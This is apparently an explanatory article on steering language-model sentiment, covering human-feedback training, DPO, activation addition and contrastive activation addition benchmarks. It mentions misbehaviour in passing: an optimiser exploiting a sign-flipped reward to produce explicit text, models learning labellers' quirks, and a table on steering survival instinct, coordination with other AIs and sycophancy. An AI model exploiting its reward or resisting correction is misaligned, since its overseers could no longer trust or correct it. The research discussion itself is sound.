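Suppose the original model continues a story neutrally 90 per cent of the time and cheerfully 10 per cent of the time, and that neutral continuations score 0 and cheerful ones score 2. With β = 1, the best model continues it cheerfully 45 per cent of the time, because 0.1 × e² is 0.74 and 0.74 / (0.9 + 0.74) is 0.45. With β = 0.5, it does so 86 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated the best achievable score by drawing many continuations from the original model and weighting each by exp(*r* / β).

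With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, training raised the score almost as much as when the algorithm had direct access to the classifier. After 2 million practice continuations, the number used in the main experiments, the trained model was still well short of the best possible model, though longer training mostly closed the gap. The researchers could measure this gap only because they knew the true reward. With human judges, they would have seen that the model improved, but not how much further it could improve.

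### What people preferred

Ziegler and colleagues then replaced the simulated person with paid labellers from Scale AI, who saw an excerpt with four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one. The researchers trained a model on 5,000 of these choices and tested it on 1,024 new excerpts, each judged by three labellers. The majority preferred this model to the original in 88 per cent of cases, and to the model trained on the review classifier in 77 per cent.

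The classifier-trained model scored well with its classifier, but people usually preferred the human-trained model's text. The classifier had learned from product reviews, while the labellers were reading fiction and had been told to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and the mood implied by events. They were judging something closer to valence than to sentiment. For example, one continuation by the human-trained model reads "The constable stood up and smiled as he saw them", which is cheerful but expresses no opinion.

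The classifier may have learned roughly the right concept but worked badly on fiction. A classifier trained on stories that people had labelled for mood would help distinguish the two explanations. In either case, the classifier did not measure what the researchers had asked people for. The mock task could not have revealed this, because it treated the classifier's scores as correct by definition.

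The 77 per cent figure is somewhat biased towards the human-trained model, because labellers from the same company made both the training choices and the final judgements. Ziegler and colleagues call such evaluation "perilous", since a model can learn the quirks of its labellers. They published samples so readers could judge for themselves.

The labellers also disagreed a good deal. The researchers measured how often two people picked the same continuation out of four:

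| Pair | Sentiment | Summaries of Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

People found it no easier to agree on sentiment than on the quality of a summary, and even the researchers who designed the task disagreed on more than a third of the choices. People agree about sentiment when a review is clearly favourable or unfavourable, but here they had to rank four continuations that the same model had written from the same excerpt, often with only slight differences in mood. This kind of human feedback is therefore much noisier than feedback from a simulated judge that always picks the higher score.

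### A reversed sign

During the project, a change to the code accidentally reversed the training goal. Ziegler and colleagues write that the bug flipped the sign of the reward, which would usually produce incoherent text, but that it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. This makes sense if "the reward" means the combined quantity *R*. Reversing all of *R* gives

−*r* + β log(π / ρ)

which pays the model both for a low score and for drifting away from normal language. Reversing the sign of the penalty as well gives

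−*r* − β log(π / ρ)

which pays the model for a low score but still keeps it close to normal language. The model therefore learned to write fluent text that the labellers would rate as badly as possible.

The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, rather than gloomy fiction, however innocent the opening. This happened because the instructions had told labellers to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if it expressed a positive attitude. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed only after it had finished.

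The accident also showed that the reward ran from cheerful text at the top to explicit text at the bottom, rather than from happy to unhappy as a scale of sentiment or valence would. The researchers had good reason to add the rule about offensive content, but it made the reward a mixture of two concepts. They would not have discovered this by checking only the positive end, which was the one they meant to use.

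### Classifier scores and human judgement

Dathathri and colleagues also compared classifier scores with human judgments for models built by others. One was CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model whose users can request a style with a code, such as a review with a rating of 5.0. The IMDB classifier found the requested sentiment in 96.6 per cent of CTRL's samples, while people found it in 76.7 per cent.

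The gap between classifier and human ratings was much larger for the human-trained sentiment model that Ziegler and colleagues had released. The classifier counted 77.8 per cent of the model's samples as positive. The human figure is 13.3 per cent in the main results and 26.7 per cent in the appendix, which is double, allowing for rounding. The lower figure may come from averaging over positive and negative text, although this model was trained only to produce positive text. Even the higher figure is about 50 points below the classifier's.

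This does not contradict the earlier finding that people preferred the human-trained model. Ziegler and colleagues had trained and tested it on passages from books, while Dathathri and colleagues gave it openings of a few words, and the text it wrote from them had a perplexity of 217. The released version was also small, with 124 million parameters.

Part of each gap between the two measures comes from the way the researchers asked the question. The IMDB classifier had to label every text positive or negative, so the original GPT-2 scored 52.2 per cent, about what guessing would give on a test with equal numbers of both. The annotators could answer that neither text had the right sentiment. Their scores for the full gradient method also ranged from 61.1 to 84.4 per cent, depending on which other model its samples were compared with.

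Madotto and colleagues steered DialoGPT, a chat model trained on Reddit conversations, towards six properties, including positive and negative sentiment. The original gradient method required a slow calculation at every token, so they also used the steered replies to train adapters, small modules added to each layer, which needed only 0.123 seconds per token. The team checked the replies from both methods with the classifier used for steering and with an external one trained on different data. On average, the steering classifier detected the intended property in 96.5 per cent of the adapters' replies, and the external classifier in 70.0 per cent. For the gradient method, the figures were 73.3 and 49.5 per cent.

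Mistakes by the external classifier may explain some of this difference, but some probably comes from text that suits the steering classifier in particular. The external classifier and human judges still agreed on the order of the methods, with the adapters first, the gradient method second and the unmodified model last. An automatic score can therefore be good enough to compare methods even when it exaggerates how well each one works.

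Madotto and colleagues read 200 of the adapters' replies and found that the model relied on a small set of words: "horrible", "terrible" and "worst" for negative replies, and "beautiful", "happy" and "wonderful" for positive ones. When someone described putting up a Christmas tree and coloured lights, the negative adapter replied "That sounds like the absolute most boring thing. EVER." The researchers think steering is easier when a property has its own vocabulary. Positive and negative words are easy to tell apart, whereas business words such as "car" and "store" also appear in many other conversations. A concept with no typical words would presumably be even harder to steer.

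Optimising harder for a high score can narrow a model's output even further. In another OpenAI experiment, researchers accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt.

### The IMDB experiment in Direct Preference Optimization

The method of Ziegler and colleagues needs a reward model and then a round of reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without both. They rearranged the formula for the best model to give the reward:

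*r* = β log(π / ρ) + β log *Z*

*Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and it depends only on the prompt. They also assumed, as many researchers do, that the probability of someone preferring one text to another depends only on the difference between the rewards. For two continuations of the same prompt, *Z* cancels out of this difference. Researchers can therefore train the language model directly on pairs of texts, by minimising

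loss = −log σ( β log(π(*w*) / ρ(*w*)) − β log(π(*l*) / ρ(*l*)) )

Here *w* is the preferred text, *l* is the rejected one, and σ converts a number into a probability. The loss for this method, called DPO, falls when the model raises the probability of *w* relative to *l*, compared with the original model.

"Direct Preference Optimization" first tested its method, DPO, on sentiment. The researchers trained GPT-2-large on IMDB reviews and had it complete reviews from their opening words. A sentiment classifier decided which of two completions was better, and the same classifier later scored the trained models. They compared DPO with PPO and several other methods in 22 training runs, varying how far the model could drift from the original. Every 100 steps, they recorded the average reward and the KL divergence from the original model. Both matter because a model can usually gain reward by drifting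 further.

DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of drift. It beat even a version of PPO that received the classifier's true scores, although DPO saw only which of two texts had scored higher. Poor information about the reward therefore cannot explain why this version of PPO did worse. Because both methods aim for the same optimum, the difference must come from how well each one optimises. The main strength of a test with a known reward is that it can separate these two possible causes.

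The same experiment cannot show whether the reward was worth optimising. Rafailov and colleagues call the classifier the "ground-truth reward function", but its scores count as the truth only within the experiment. They had replaced the default classifier because its rewards were "somewhat inaccurate". If they had kept it, its scores would have counted as the truth instead, and an optimiser that exploited the errors would have looked better. The paper's human study covers only summaries, so it does not show whether people found the DPO-trained reviews more positive.

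Rafailov and colleagues also tested DPO on tasks without a known reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting. In a direct comparison with PPO, people preferred DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. DPO's advantage on sentiment therefore carried over, although the researchers could not have predicted its size from the sentiment result.

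### The same test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the IMDB task, often with the same set-up. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) includes the dataset for consistency with the DPO paper. Reusing the task makes results easier to compare, but a task can then remain standard mainly because earlier researchers chose it.

*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) applies the test to a method closer to steering vectors. The method changes the hidden states of a model already trained with DPO. At one strength, four versions of it reached rewards between 0.916 and 0.963. The version with the highest reward also drifted furthest from the original model, so the paper does not call any version the best.

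*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) tries to make the simulated judge more realistic by training its reward models from one sentiment classifier and evaluating the results with another. This can expose a model that has learned the quirks of the first classifier, unless both classifiers make the same mistakes. The paper still calls the second classifier the ground truth, and no person checks its scores.

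Other papers simulate people who disagree. In *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), a majority cares only about brevity, while a minority's score is 70 per cent positive sentiment and 30 per cent brevity. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) varies the proportions of three simulated groups to test how well a method works when the population shifts. These experiments can test whether a method handles a known kind of disagreement, but the labellers in the 2019 study disagreed in ways nobody had written down as a formula, and each labeller may also have been inconsistent.

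Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, studied which pairs of texts are most worth paying people to label, and used the sentiment task as one step in a series of tests. They began with artificial problems that fit their theory exactly, then trained GPT-2-large on IMDB with only 175 labelled pairs. They chose this task because it involves a real language model but still has a "well-defined proxy reward". Their selection method gave more reward than arbitrary selection for the same amount of drift. They then moved to conversations between people and an AI assistant, where no such reward exists, and had GPT-4.1 compare the replies. Their method also did better there, at both labelling budgets they report in detail. This is better evidence that the method is useful than another sentiment classifier would have given, though the judge was again a model.

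## Steering by adding the difference between "Love" and "Hate"

Activation addition (ActAdd) needs only two short prompts, whereas classifier gradients and reward training both need a scorer and repeated optimisation. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a language model on both prompts, subtracted one set of activations from the other and added the difference to the activations of a third text. In their best-known example, adding the difference between "Love" and "Hate" turned an insult into a declaration of love. The cheese vector for the maze network was an earlier use of the same idea.

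### The procedure

The researcher chooses two contrasting prompts, a layer and a coefficient, which is a number that sets the strength. The method then has five steps:

1. Run the model on the first prompt and record the residual stream at every token, just before the chosen layer.
2. Do the same with the second prompt.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, token by token.
4. Multiply the difference by the coefficient.
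5. Run the model on a new text, add the result to the residual stream at the first few tokens, just before the same layer, and let the remaining layers continue as usual.

Suppose each prompt is a single token and each activation holds two numbers. If "Love" gives (3, 1) and "Hate" gives (−1, 2), the difference is (4, −1), and multiplying it by a coefficient of 5 gives (20, −5). If the new text has the activation (−2, 6) at its first token, adding this scaled difference changes the activation to (18, 1).

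GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each layer, so the stream's direction matters more than its length. When scaled to length one, the activation in the example changes from (−0.32, 0.95) before steering to (1.00, 0.06) after. At this token, the later layers now receive mostly the steering vector and very little of the original text.

The experiment used GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and activations of 1,600 numbers. The researchers recorded the activations for "Love" and "Hate" before layer 6, subtracted the second from the first, and multiplied the difference by 5. They added the result before the same layer as the model processed the prompt "I hate you because". The unsteered model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen," while the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

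GPT-2 puts the same marker at the start of every text, so the difference between the two prompts is zero there. It keeps "Love" as one token but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so the researchers padded "Love" with a space to make the lengths match. This gave them two vectors, one for each remaining token position. In the prompt "I hate you because", they added the first vector at "I" and the second at "hate", and left the other two words unchanged. Attention heads in later layers carried the change forward to "because", where the model predicts the next word.

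The vector can be large compared with the activations it changes. Turner and colleagues measured a similar vector, "Anger" minus "Calm", and found it about as long as the activations at the tokens where they added it. They used a coefficient of 10, so they estimated that the vector made up around 90 per cent of the input to the next layers at those tokens. If "Love" minus "Hate" is of similar size, it made up about five sixths of the input at "I" and "hate". The reversal may then come partly from obscuring the word "hate" in the input to later layers. At such strengths, adding a vector is close to activation patching, which replaces the activation.

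### Why the demonstration persuaded people

The team posted the result on 13 May 2023. GreaterWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Activation Engineering*, lists it with 436 points and 97 comments. One commenter called it "the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment I've seen", but by 25 May the same person had ranked training from human feedback above it.

Readers could see the effect without a classifier, because "I hate you because" would not normally lead to a declaration of love. The method also took little work. In 2022, other researchers had already changed the sentiment of GPT-2's output with steering vectors, but they had to find each vector by gradient descent. Turner's team used one contrast pair and no training, and found most of its working pairs within minutes.

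The result is also more informative about the model because the vector was not optimised. Makelov and colleagues had to search for the misleading directions that worked through normally inactive parts of a network. "Love" minus "Hate" is the difference between two ordinary runs, so nobody chose its 1,600 numbers at each token for their effect. This only partly protects against misleading results, because the researchers did choose the prompts, layer and coefficient, and the large coefficient probably puts the model in states it never reached in training.

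One reader objected that the team had adapted a well-explored idea from image models, in which researchers had long made faces smile by adding a "smile vector". Another asked for a quantitative comparison with methods that edit a model's weights. The original post had compared activation addition only with a one-word prompt, and later benchmarks showed much weaker results than the examples had suggested.

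### Selected examples and failures

The researchers disclosed that for most demonstrations, they generated three pairs of completions and published the most compelling. The "so beautiful" completion was the best of thirty, because they wanted a striking change without profanity. The best of three for the same prompt was milder. In that completion, the steered model wrote "I hate you because you're a wonderful person."

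The team also tried different contrast pairs until some worked, and left out one of twelve promising vectors because its first three completions were unimpressive. The examples therefore show what activation addition can do, but give little evidence of how often it succeeds. The choice of sampling settings is less of a concern, because the team fixed them in advance and the demonstrations also worked at settings chosen by an outside researcher who did not know the original ones.

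"Speaking French" was one of the four candidates in Turner's prediction exercise, but the researchers spent about an hour looking for a vector for it and didn't find one. When they subtracted "My name is" from "Je m'appelle", the model wrote in English that "The 'appelle' is a mare." A reader later got French-looking text from the smallest GPT-2 by adding 56 vectors, made from sentences that began in English and ended in French. The text made little sense, but even without steering, that model drifted into Spanish when the reader gave it a French prompt. The researchers' contrast pair was poor, and GPT-2 may not have known enough French to test a better one, so their failure didn't show that the method can't change the language of a text.

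Another reader questioned whether the method needed "Hate". The team had reported that adding "Love" alone worked badly, even with a coefficient of 10. The reader compared completions made by adding five times "Love" with completions made by adding five times the difference between "Love" and "Hate", without knowing which were which. The reader found the "Love" completions more loving in 15 cases and the difference completions more loving in 12, and found each kind more coherent in 13. Turner replied that the evidence for using pairs came from early tests, probably with other prompts, and that he had no experiment to cite.

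This was a small test by one person, but if "Love" works as well by itself, the example provides little evidence that subtracting "Hate" isolated anything. The subtraction should remove whatever the two prompts share and leave mostly sentiment.

The effect of a vector made from a single pair can also depend on spelling. Adding "Anger" minus "Calm" made GPT-2-XL produce angry text, but the same words with a lower-case "a" and "c", and a space before "anger", had little effect. The two vectors had similar lengths, so length does not explain the difference. Averaging over many pairs should reduce such noise. Hao (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, found diminishing returns from adding examples at around 80, far more than the two prompts used here.

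Turner and colleagues later repeated five demonstrations on Llama-13B, with the same layers and coefficients. "Love" minus "Hate" worked again, and so did "Intent to praise" minus "Intent to hurt". Vectors for anger, for avoiding talk of people getting hurt, and for moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome all failed, though they might have worked with different settings. The two that worked were the ones closest to sentiment, and a team that had repeated only those would have concluded that the method carried over easily.

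### Is the vector just an extra word?

Adding the vector might have the same effect as writing "Love" at the front of the prompt, which would make activation addition an awkward form of prompting. The researchers tested this idea in two ways, though with vectors for anger and weddings instead of "Love" minus "Hate".

In the first test, the researchers subtracted the embedding of "Calm" from that of "Anger", before any layer had processed either word. They added the difference before layer 20, where the full steering vector had worked, but the completions were hardly any angrier. Because activations are much smaller at the start of the network, the researchers also took the difference just before layer 2 and added that before layer 20. With this vector, the model sometimes wrote insults and sometimes "you're a nice person". Enlarging it about 2.9 times, to match the length of the full steering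 vector, helped, but it was still less effective than the full vector.

The layers in between therefore contribute something that the words alone lack. But an ordinary word in a prompt also passes through those layers, so this test rules out only the simplest version of the sceptic's idea.

The second test compared the vector with a prompt. GPT-4 wrote essays about the wedding industry and the shipping industry, and the researchers measured how well GPT-2-XL predicted each sentence. They either added a vector for "weddings" before layer 16 or put the word "weddings" in front of the sentence. The table gives the model's perplexity as a multiple of its normal value, so a number below 1 means the model predicted the sentences better than normal.

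| Sentences | Vector added | Word added |
|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| About shipping | 0.994 | 1.132 |

Adding the vector and putting the word "weddings" at the front made the wedding sentences easier to predict by a similar amount. But the word also made the shipping sentences 13 per cent harder to predict, while the vector left them almost unchanged, so the two methods are evidently not equivalent. A careful prompt might have had fewer side effects, and the researchers acknowledged that no competent prompt writer would start with "weddings" alone.

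Other observations suggest that the vector does carry some information about particular words. The researchers made one vector by subtracting the activations for "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those for "I talk about weddings constantly". The steered model then wrote "I'm going to talk about weddings a lot", repeating part of the steering prompt, which the researchers found mysterious because they had added the vector only at layer 20. At a token where they had added a vector for "wedding", the model's top predictions included "party", "ceremony" and "dress". A reader pointed out that these words naturally follow "wedding", so the vector seems to act much like the word itself at the tokens where it is added.

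### Random vectors and damage to the model

To test whether any large disturbance would change GPT-2-XL's tone, the researchers generated random vectors with the same length at each token as "Anger" minus "Calm". At a coefficient of 1, a random vector had little visible effect. At a coefficient of 10, the one at which the anger vector worked, the output shifted noticeably (for example, the model began calling Shrek "she") but stayed about as coherent as before.

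The researchers also used KL divergence to measure how much each kind of vector changed the model's predictions over dozens of prompts. The random vector usually changed them more than the anger vector did. They concluded that the anger vector acts on a narrower set of words, which is consistent with this result. But KL divergence measures any change in the predictions, not just changes related to anger. Counting angry completions under both vectors would have been a more direct control.

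Most of the evidence that steering leaves other abilities intact also comes from tests with weddings. A wedding vector had a negligible effect on GPT-2-XL's ability to complete 29,774 general-knowledge sentences, such as one about what a salad spinner removes. Weddings suited such tests because a program can count words like "bride" and "honeymoon". The most thorough early tests therefore used a topic vector rather than the most famous vector, which was about sentiment.

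In one early test of sentiment, the team added a vector for "worst" and measured how well the model predicted reviews of a Las Vegas buffet restaurant, 100 each of positive, neutral and negative ones. Negative reviews became roughly 4 per cent easier to predict at the better layers, and the gain was smallest for positive reviews. Unexpectedly, all three kinds became easier to predict at most layers. The vector may have conveyed that the text was a review as well as that it was negative. The researchers called it more disruptive than the wedding vector because it changed unrelated text more.

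### The October 2024 benchmark

By October 2024, the researchers had added a standard test with "Love" minus "Hate". They gave the model IMDB reviews and tried to make it continue each one with the opposite sentiment. They used SiEBERT, a sentiment classifier, to check whether the sentiment had changed, and a version of GPT-3 to measure disfluency. This test is harder than "I hate you because", since the reviews are longer and the researchers normally applied the steering only to the first few tokens.

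They steered two models, OPT and LLaMA-3, and compared the results with several other methods. FUDGE uses a trained classifier to adjust the probabilities of the next token. PREADD compares the model's predictions with and without extra text in the prompt, then exaggerates or reverses the difference.

| Method | Success, positive to negative | Success, negative to positive | Disfluency, negative to positive |
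|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered OPT | 0.175 | 0.445 | 9.38 |
| Unsteered LLaMA-3 | 0.138 | 0.417 | 6.09 |
| Prompted OPT | 0.307 | 0.365 | 50.9 |
| FUDGE | 0.532 | 0.551 | 22.7 |
| PREADD on OPT | 0.631 | 0.624 | 67.1 |
| ActAdd on OPT | 0.432 | 0.564 | 20.95 |
| ActAdd on LLaMA-3 | 0.268 | 0.669 | 15.2 |

Turner and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results for steering from negative to positive because activation addition had the highest score, 0.669 on LLaMA-3. But PREADD's 0.624 was on OPT, where activation addition reached only 0.564. From positive to negative, activation addition was well behind PREADD on either model.

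The baselines also differed. The scores for the rival methods came from the earlier PREADD paper, which used different sampling settings. Turner's team found that unsteered OPT turned negative reviews positive much more often than that paper had reported, and used its own figure for the baseline. This probably explains why OPT appears to do worse when prompted to be positive (0.365) than without such a prompt (0.445). The rival methods may have started from a lower success rate, which makes the comparison even less secure.

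Activation addition raised success over its own baseline by 12 percentage points on OPT and 25 on LLaMA-3, though disfluency more than doubled on both models. The method clearly had an effect, but the claim that it was the best method was much weaker.

### The revised comparison

A later version of the paper withdrew the claim. The researchers steered LLaMA-3.1-8B and compared every method with a single unsteered baseline. They added stronger competing methods, including Language Model Arithmetic (LMA), which combines the predictions of several models and can also use a classifier. They measured sentiment with a different classifier, Twitter-roBERTa, and disfluency with LLaMA-3.1-8B instead of GPT-3. They also sampled from all possible next tokens, whereas the older experiments had sampled only from the most probable ones.

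| Method | Success, positive to negative | Success, negative to positive | Disfluency, positive to negative | Disfluency, negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.207 | 0.200 | 17.23 | 18.49 |
| Prompted | 0.265 | 0.246 | 17.94 | 18.36 |
| SelfDebias | 0.275 | 0.236 | 18.46 | 20.35 |
| FUDGE | 0.367 | 0.302 | 17.93 | 19.75 |
| ActAdd | 0.395 | 0.349 | 29.18 | 29.30 |
| PREADD | 0.420 | 0.339 | 19.30 | 19.05 |
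| LMA | 0.423 | 0.378 | 16.74 | 16.69 |
| LMA with classifier | 0.471 | 0.459 | 17.01 | 17.51 |

The best rival, LMA with a classifier, shows how much improvement was possible on this test. From positive to negative, activation addition achieved 71 per cent of that gain:

(0.395 − 0.207) / (0.471 − 0.207) = 0.188 / 0.264 = 71%

From negative to positive, it achieved 58 per cent:

(0.349 − 0.200) / (0.459 − 0.200) = 0.149 / 0.259 = 58%

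This is a respectable result for a vector made from two words. In both directions, the gain was just over three times that of prompting. Even so, the steered model failed to reverse the sentiment of at least six in ten reviews, so steering is less reliable than the "so beautiful" example suggests.

Steering this way made the text less fluent. Disfluency, measured as perplexity, rose by 69 per cent in one direction (from 17.23 to 29.18) and by 58 per cent in the other (from 18.49 to 29.30). A perplexity of 17 means that the judging model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 17 equally likely tokens, so text at 29 is considerably harder to predict. A sudden change of sentiment will raise perplexity a little, but the reversals alone cannot explain the increase, because the best rival method reversed more reviews and had lower disfluency than the unsteered model.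 Hao also found that steering vectors made from contrasts worsen perplexity.

On the LLaMA models, the gain over no steering fell from 25 points to 15 in the negative-to-positive direction but rose from 13 to 19 in the other, so the drop from 0.669 to 0.349 doesn't mean the method had become half as good. The large difference between the two directions, which had produced the record score, mostly disappeared. The researchers changed the model, sampling and classifier together, so their results don't show which of these was responsible.

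They also revised their claim about reducing toxic language, which they had tested with the same "Love" minus "Hate" vector. On one set of prompts, the vector lowered the toxicity score by 20 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the best method. On posts from the forum /pol/, it lowered the score by 6 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the best method, and disfluency rose from 19.3 to 48.0. They had called the method "lightweight and effective" in the October paper, but changed this to "lightweight and sometimes effective" in the later version.

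### What people notice in steered text

All these benchmarks used a classifier to judge whether steering had worked. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) had people judge the steered text instead. They describe this as the first human evaluation of activation steering, although in 2019 Dathathri and colleagues had asked people to judge text steered by classifier gradients.

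They built their vectors from 53,994 Reddit comments labelled by emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its comments and subtracted the mean of the other categories' averages. They added this vector at every layer of a LLaMA-3 model and at each generation step. Their method has almost nothing in common with activation addition except the subtraction and the addition, so their results don't measure how well "Love" minus "Hate" works.

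The model answered each of 19 prompts, such as "Describe a piece of art", once for every combination of six emotions and eight steering strengths from 0 to 0.35. Each of 190 people rated the 48 texts for one prompt, so ten people rated each text. They rated the intensity of all six emotions and how comprehensible the text was on scales from 0 to 7.

Steering worked for five of the six emotions, but surprise hardly changed. At a steering strength of 0.30, the average rating for joy peaked at 4.63, up from 2.57, and sadness rose from 1.35 to 3.68. The table shows the other three emotions, with the intensity of the intended emotion before the slash and comprehensibility after it.

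| Strength | Anger | Disgust | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 / 5.91 | 0.75 / 5.83 | 0.85 / 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 1.63 / 5.66 | 1.98 / 5.70 | 2.17 / 5.69 |
| 0.25 | 2.95 / 5.16 | 4.54 / 4.66 | 4.03 / 5.22 |
| 0.35 | 3.10 / 4.10 | 4.86 / 2.77 | 4.80 / 4.11 |

Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, where the texts were nearly as easy to understand as unsteered ones. At that strength, though, people reported only about a third of the increase in anger, disgust or fear that they reported at 0.35. Stronger steering made the texts harder to understand, especially for disgust, where comprehensibility fell by more than half. It fell much less for joy and sadness, so there is probably no single safe strength for all emotions.

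The researchers also compared human ratings of each emotion with scores from an automatic emotion classifier. The correlation was 0.985 for disgust, 0.973 for fear, 0.971 for sadness, 0.813 for joy, 0.758 for anger and 0.157 for surprise, with an average of 0.776. This average measures agreement about the intensity of emotions, although the paper's abstract presents it as agreement about text quality. The paper reports that human and automatic ratings of quality began to fall at around the same steering strength. However, the language model that wrote the texts also produced the automatic ratings of comprehensibility, so those ratings were hardly independent.

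Each of these high correlations is based on only eight pairs of averages, one pair for each steering strength. If people and the classifier both give higher scores as steering gets stronger, the correlation will be high even if they disagree about many individual texts. Single raters often disagreed with one another, and only the averages over ten people were reliable. The classifier is therefore a reasonable guide to whether more steering produces more of an emotion, but the correlations don't show that it can replace a person in judging a particular text.

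The classifier also missed a side effect that people noticed, which was that several negative emotions rose together. Its scores mostly rose for the intended emotion and stayed stable or fell for the others. Steering towards anger at the highest strength raised people's average rating for disgust from 0.70 to 2.68, close to the 3.10 for anger itself. The anger vector may partly have represented negative valence, much as a direction built from "honest" and "dishonest" could represent good and bad.

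Steering changed some of the content as well as the phrasing, although Diallo and colleagues describe style as a filter that alters the phrasing and leaves the facts alone. When they asked for a typical day in the life of a 1980s family, the unsteered output included bacon at breakfast and board games after dinner. The output steered towards anger included a mother who could not afford a washing machine and children who wore the same clothes every day.

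## Whether results on sentiment carry over to other concepts

Testing a method on sentiment alone can't show whether the results carry over to other concepts. Since 2023, several groups have tested steering methods on many concepts and found that a method can work well on one and fail on another. Few of them included sentiment, so there is little evidence on whether it is an unusually easy case, although it was not in the closest comparison so far.

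### Contrastive activation addition on seven behaviours

Activation addition with one pair of prompts worked for "Love" minus "Hate" but failed for French. Rimsky and colleagues averaged over hundreds of contrast pairs instead, and called their method contrastive activation addition (CAA). Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answers. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. One copy ends with the letter for "yes" and the other with the letter for "no". The researchers record the activation *a* at the answer letter and compute

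*v* = average of [*a*(question, answer showing the behaviour) − *a*(question, opposite answer)]

They then add a multiple of *v* to the residual stream at one layer, at every token after the user's prompt.

"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" tested CAA on seven behaviours of Llama 2 Chat, none of which was sentiment. The table shows the average probability, over 50 questions, that the 13-billion-parameter model gave to the answer showing each behaviour.

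| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting changes to its goals) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Myopic reward (preferring rewards now) | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

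Adding the vector instead of subtracting it raised the probability by 38 percentage points for corrigibility but only 4 for sycophancy. Adding the sycophancy vector made the model slightly less sycophantic than no steering. The researchers steered at layer 13, although layers 14 and 15 usually worked best in this model, so the method may do somewhat better than these figures suggest. In open-ended answers rated by GPT-4, steering moved all seven behaviours in the intended direction. The researchers kept the multipliers small because large ones made the text worse.

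### Forty datasets and many answers pushed the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied CAA to 40 datasets, mostly about an assistant's personality and opinions, in a Llama 2 and a Qwen 1.5 model. They steered with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit difference between the two answers. They defined steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to the logit difference at each multiplier. If the logit difference is −1 at a multiplier of −1 and rises in a straight line to 3 at a multiplier of 1, the steerability is 2.

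They also calculated this slope for each question separately, which earlier studies had not done. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, so adding the vector made the desired answer less likely. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in about a third of answers across 36 datasets, with a range from 3 to 50 per cent. A vector with a positive average effect can therefore still be close to useless for any particular question.

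Some of this unevenness comes from the test format. Tan and colleagues balanced the data so that the desired answer was A as often as B, but the corrigibility vector still worked better when the desired answer was B, and a vector for another behaviour worked better when it was A. Free-text tests avoid this problem.

Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.769. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The choice of test concept therefore matters, because two researchers using the same method and model could reach opposite conclusions if they started with different datasets. But datasets also differ in size and quality, and Tan and colleagues noted that some behaviours might have been unsteerable because their datasets were too small or poor.

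Braun and colleagues tested whether better prompts would improve steering. They built vectors for every dataset using seven types of prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no type clearly did best, and datasets that were hard to steer with one were usually hard to steer with the others. Rewording the prompts doesn't seem to make a difficult behaviour easier to steer.

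Tan and colleagues also applied vectors under new prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors carried over less well when the new prompt changed the model's ordinary behaviour more. This may favour sentiment as a test concept, since language models produce both praise and complaints without steering, while researchers in AI safety often want to steer a model towards something it rarely does.

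### How separation can flatter a method

An illustration with made-up numbers shows why the same method can succeed on one concept and fail on another. Suppose a researcher measures the activations of equally many positive and negative examples along one direction. Each group forms a normal, bell-shaped cluster, both clusters have the same spread, and their means lie *d* standard deviations apart. The best threshold is halfway between the means, and an example falls on the wrong side if it strays more than *d*/2 towards the other cluster. The threshold is therefore right with probability

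Φ(*d*/2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations above its mean. This gives about 93 per cent at *d* = 3 and 69 per cent at *d* = 1.

The same distance affects steering, because adding the difference between the two means moves every negative example by *d*. This raises the share of negative examples on the positive side from 7 to 93 per cent at *d* = 3, but only from 31 to 69 per cent at *d* = 1.

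Suppose a poor method finds a direction 60 degrees away from the best one. If each cluster is spread equally in every direction, the distance between the clusters along the poor direction is half the distance along the best one, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5.

| Distance between the clusters | Accuracy with the best direction | Accuracy with a direction 60 degrees off |
|---|---|---|
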